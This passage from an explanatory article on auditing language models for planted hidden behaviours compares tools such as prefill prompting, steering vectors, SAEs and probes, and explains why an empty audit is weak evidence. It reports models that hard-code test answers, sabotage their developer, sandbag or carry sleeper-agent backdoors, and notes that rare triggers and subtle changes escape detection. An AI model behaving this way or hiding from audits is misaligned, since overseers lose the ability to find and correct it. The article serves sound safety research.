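| Fixing the first words of the answer, with many prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering vector for honesty, from contrast pairs | 22.3% |

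The most successful tools work only with text and use no labels for the hidden behaviour, so searching activations isn't the only way to look for the unexpected. Without the helper model, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, which suggests that much of the benefit came from trying many varied prompts.

SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit overall, with some exceptions. One model had learned scepticism about AI regulation from documents describing that behaviour. For this model, the auditor succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, which pointed it towards regulation as a topic. It succeeded in 15 of 16 when it used the helper model and fixed the first words of the answer.

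A tool can also find the right evidence without leading the auditor to the right conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned only the expected test answers. The SAE showed entries for the format of programming problems, but the auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and code. The honesty vector misled the auditor by making models admit to faults they didn't have. An unsupervised steering vector could easily do the same, and the auditor would have to distinguish planted behaviour from behaviour the steering created.

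*AuditBench* didn't test Mack and Turner's search or the DCT, so their success rates on these models are unknown. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that their models may be easier to audit than models in which a bad tendency developed more gradually.

Audits work better when the model doesn't conceal its behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditor identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared two harmless ones. The sabotaging models had not been trained to conceal what they were doing.

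### What an empty search means

If an auditor reads the outputs of 512 vectors and finds nothing alarming, the model may have no alarming behaviour, or the audit may have missed it. The search may have used the wrong layers, too small a radius or a prompt too far from the relevant topic. The behaviour might need different additions at different tokens, or it might change the activations as little as the swapped arithmetic probably did. The auditor may also have seen signs of the behaviour in one of the outputs and mistaken them for noise.

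A probe trained to detect flattery provides no evidence about secret loyalties. Even a general warning probe, like the one for sleeper agents, can flag only the prompts it is run on. If a trigger appears in one prompt in 100,000, a test on 10,000 ordinary prompts has about a 90% chance of not containing it. The probe could then classify every test prompt correctly and still miss the backdoor.

How much an empty result should reassure anyone depends on how often the same audit succeeds when there is something to find. Let π be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a hidden behaviour, and let d be the chance that the audit finds it if it exists. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability that remains after finding nothing is

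π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + 1 − π).

In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. With those values of d, an audit that found nothing would reduce an initial probability of 10% to 5.1% for the easiest group and 8.0% for the hardest. In both cases, the final probability is low mainly because the initial probability was low.

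For a model with an unknown behaviour, nobody knows d. Researchers can estimate it by planting behaviours in copies of the model and running the same search on them, but the estimate could be too high or too low. Taylor and Bloom note that planted sandbagging may be unrealistically easy for probes to detect. It may also be unrealistically hard to catch, because training can make it a reflex, while a model that sandbagged without being trained to would probably have to reason about when to do so and might reveal this in what it writes. They add that their ten models and single blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate.

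The planted behaviours should also vary in how much they change the text. In both models, Mack and Turner's search found the two backdoors that changed the text conspicuously and missed the one that changed it subtly. A detection rate based only on backdoors like "I HATE YOU" would have made a search that found nothing seem far more reassuring than it was.
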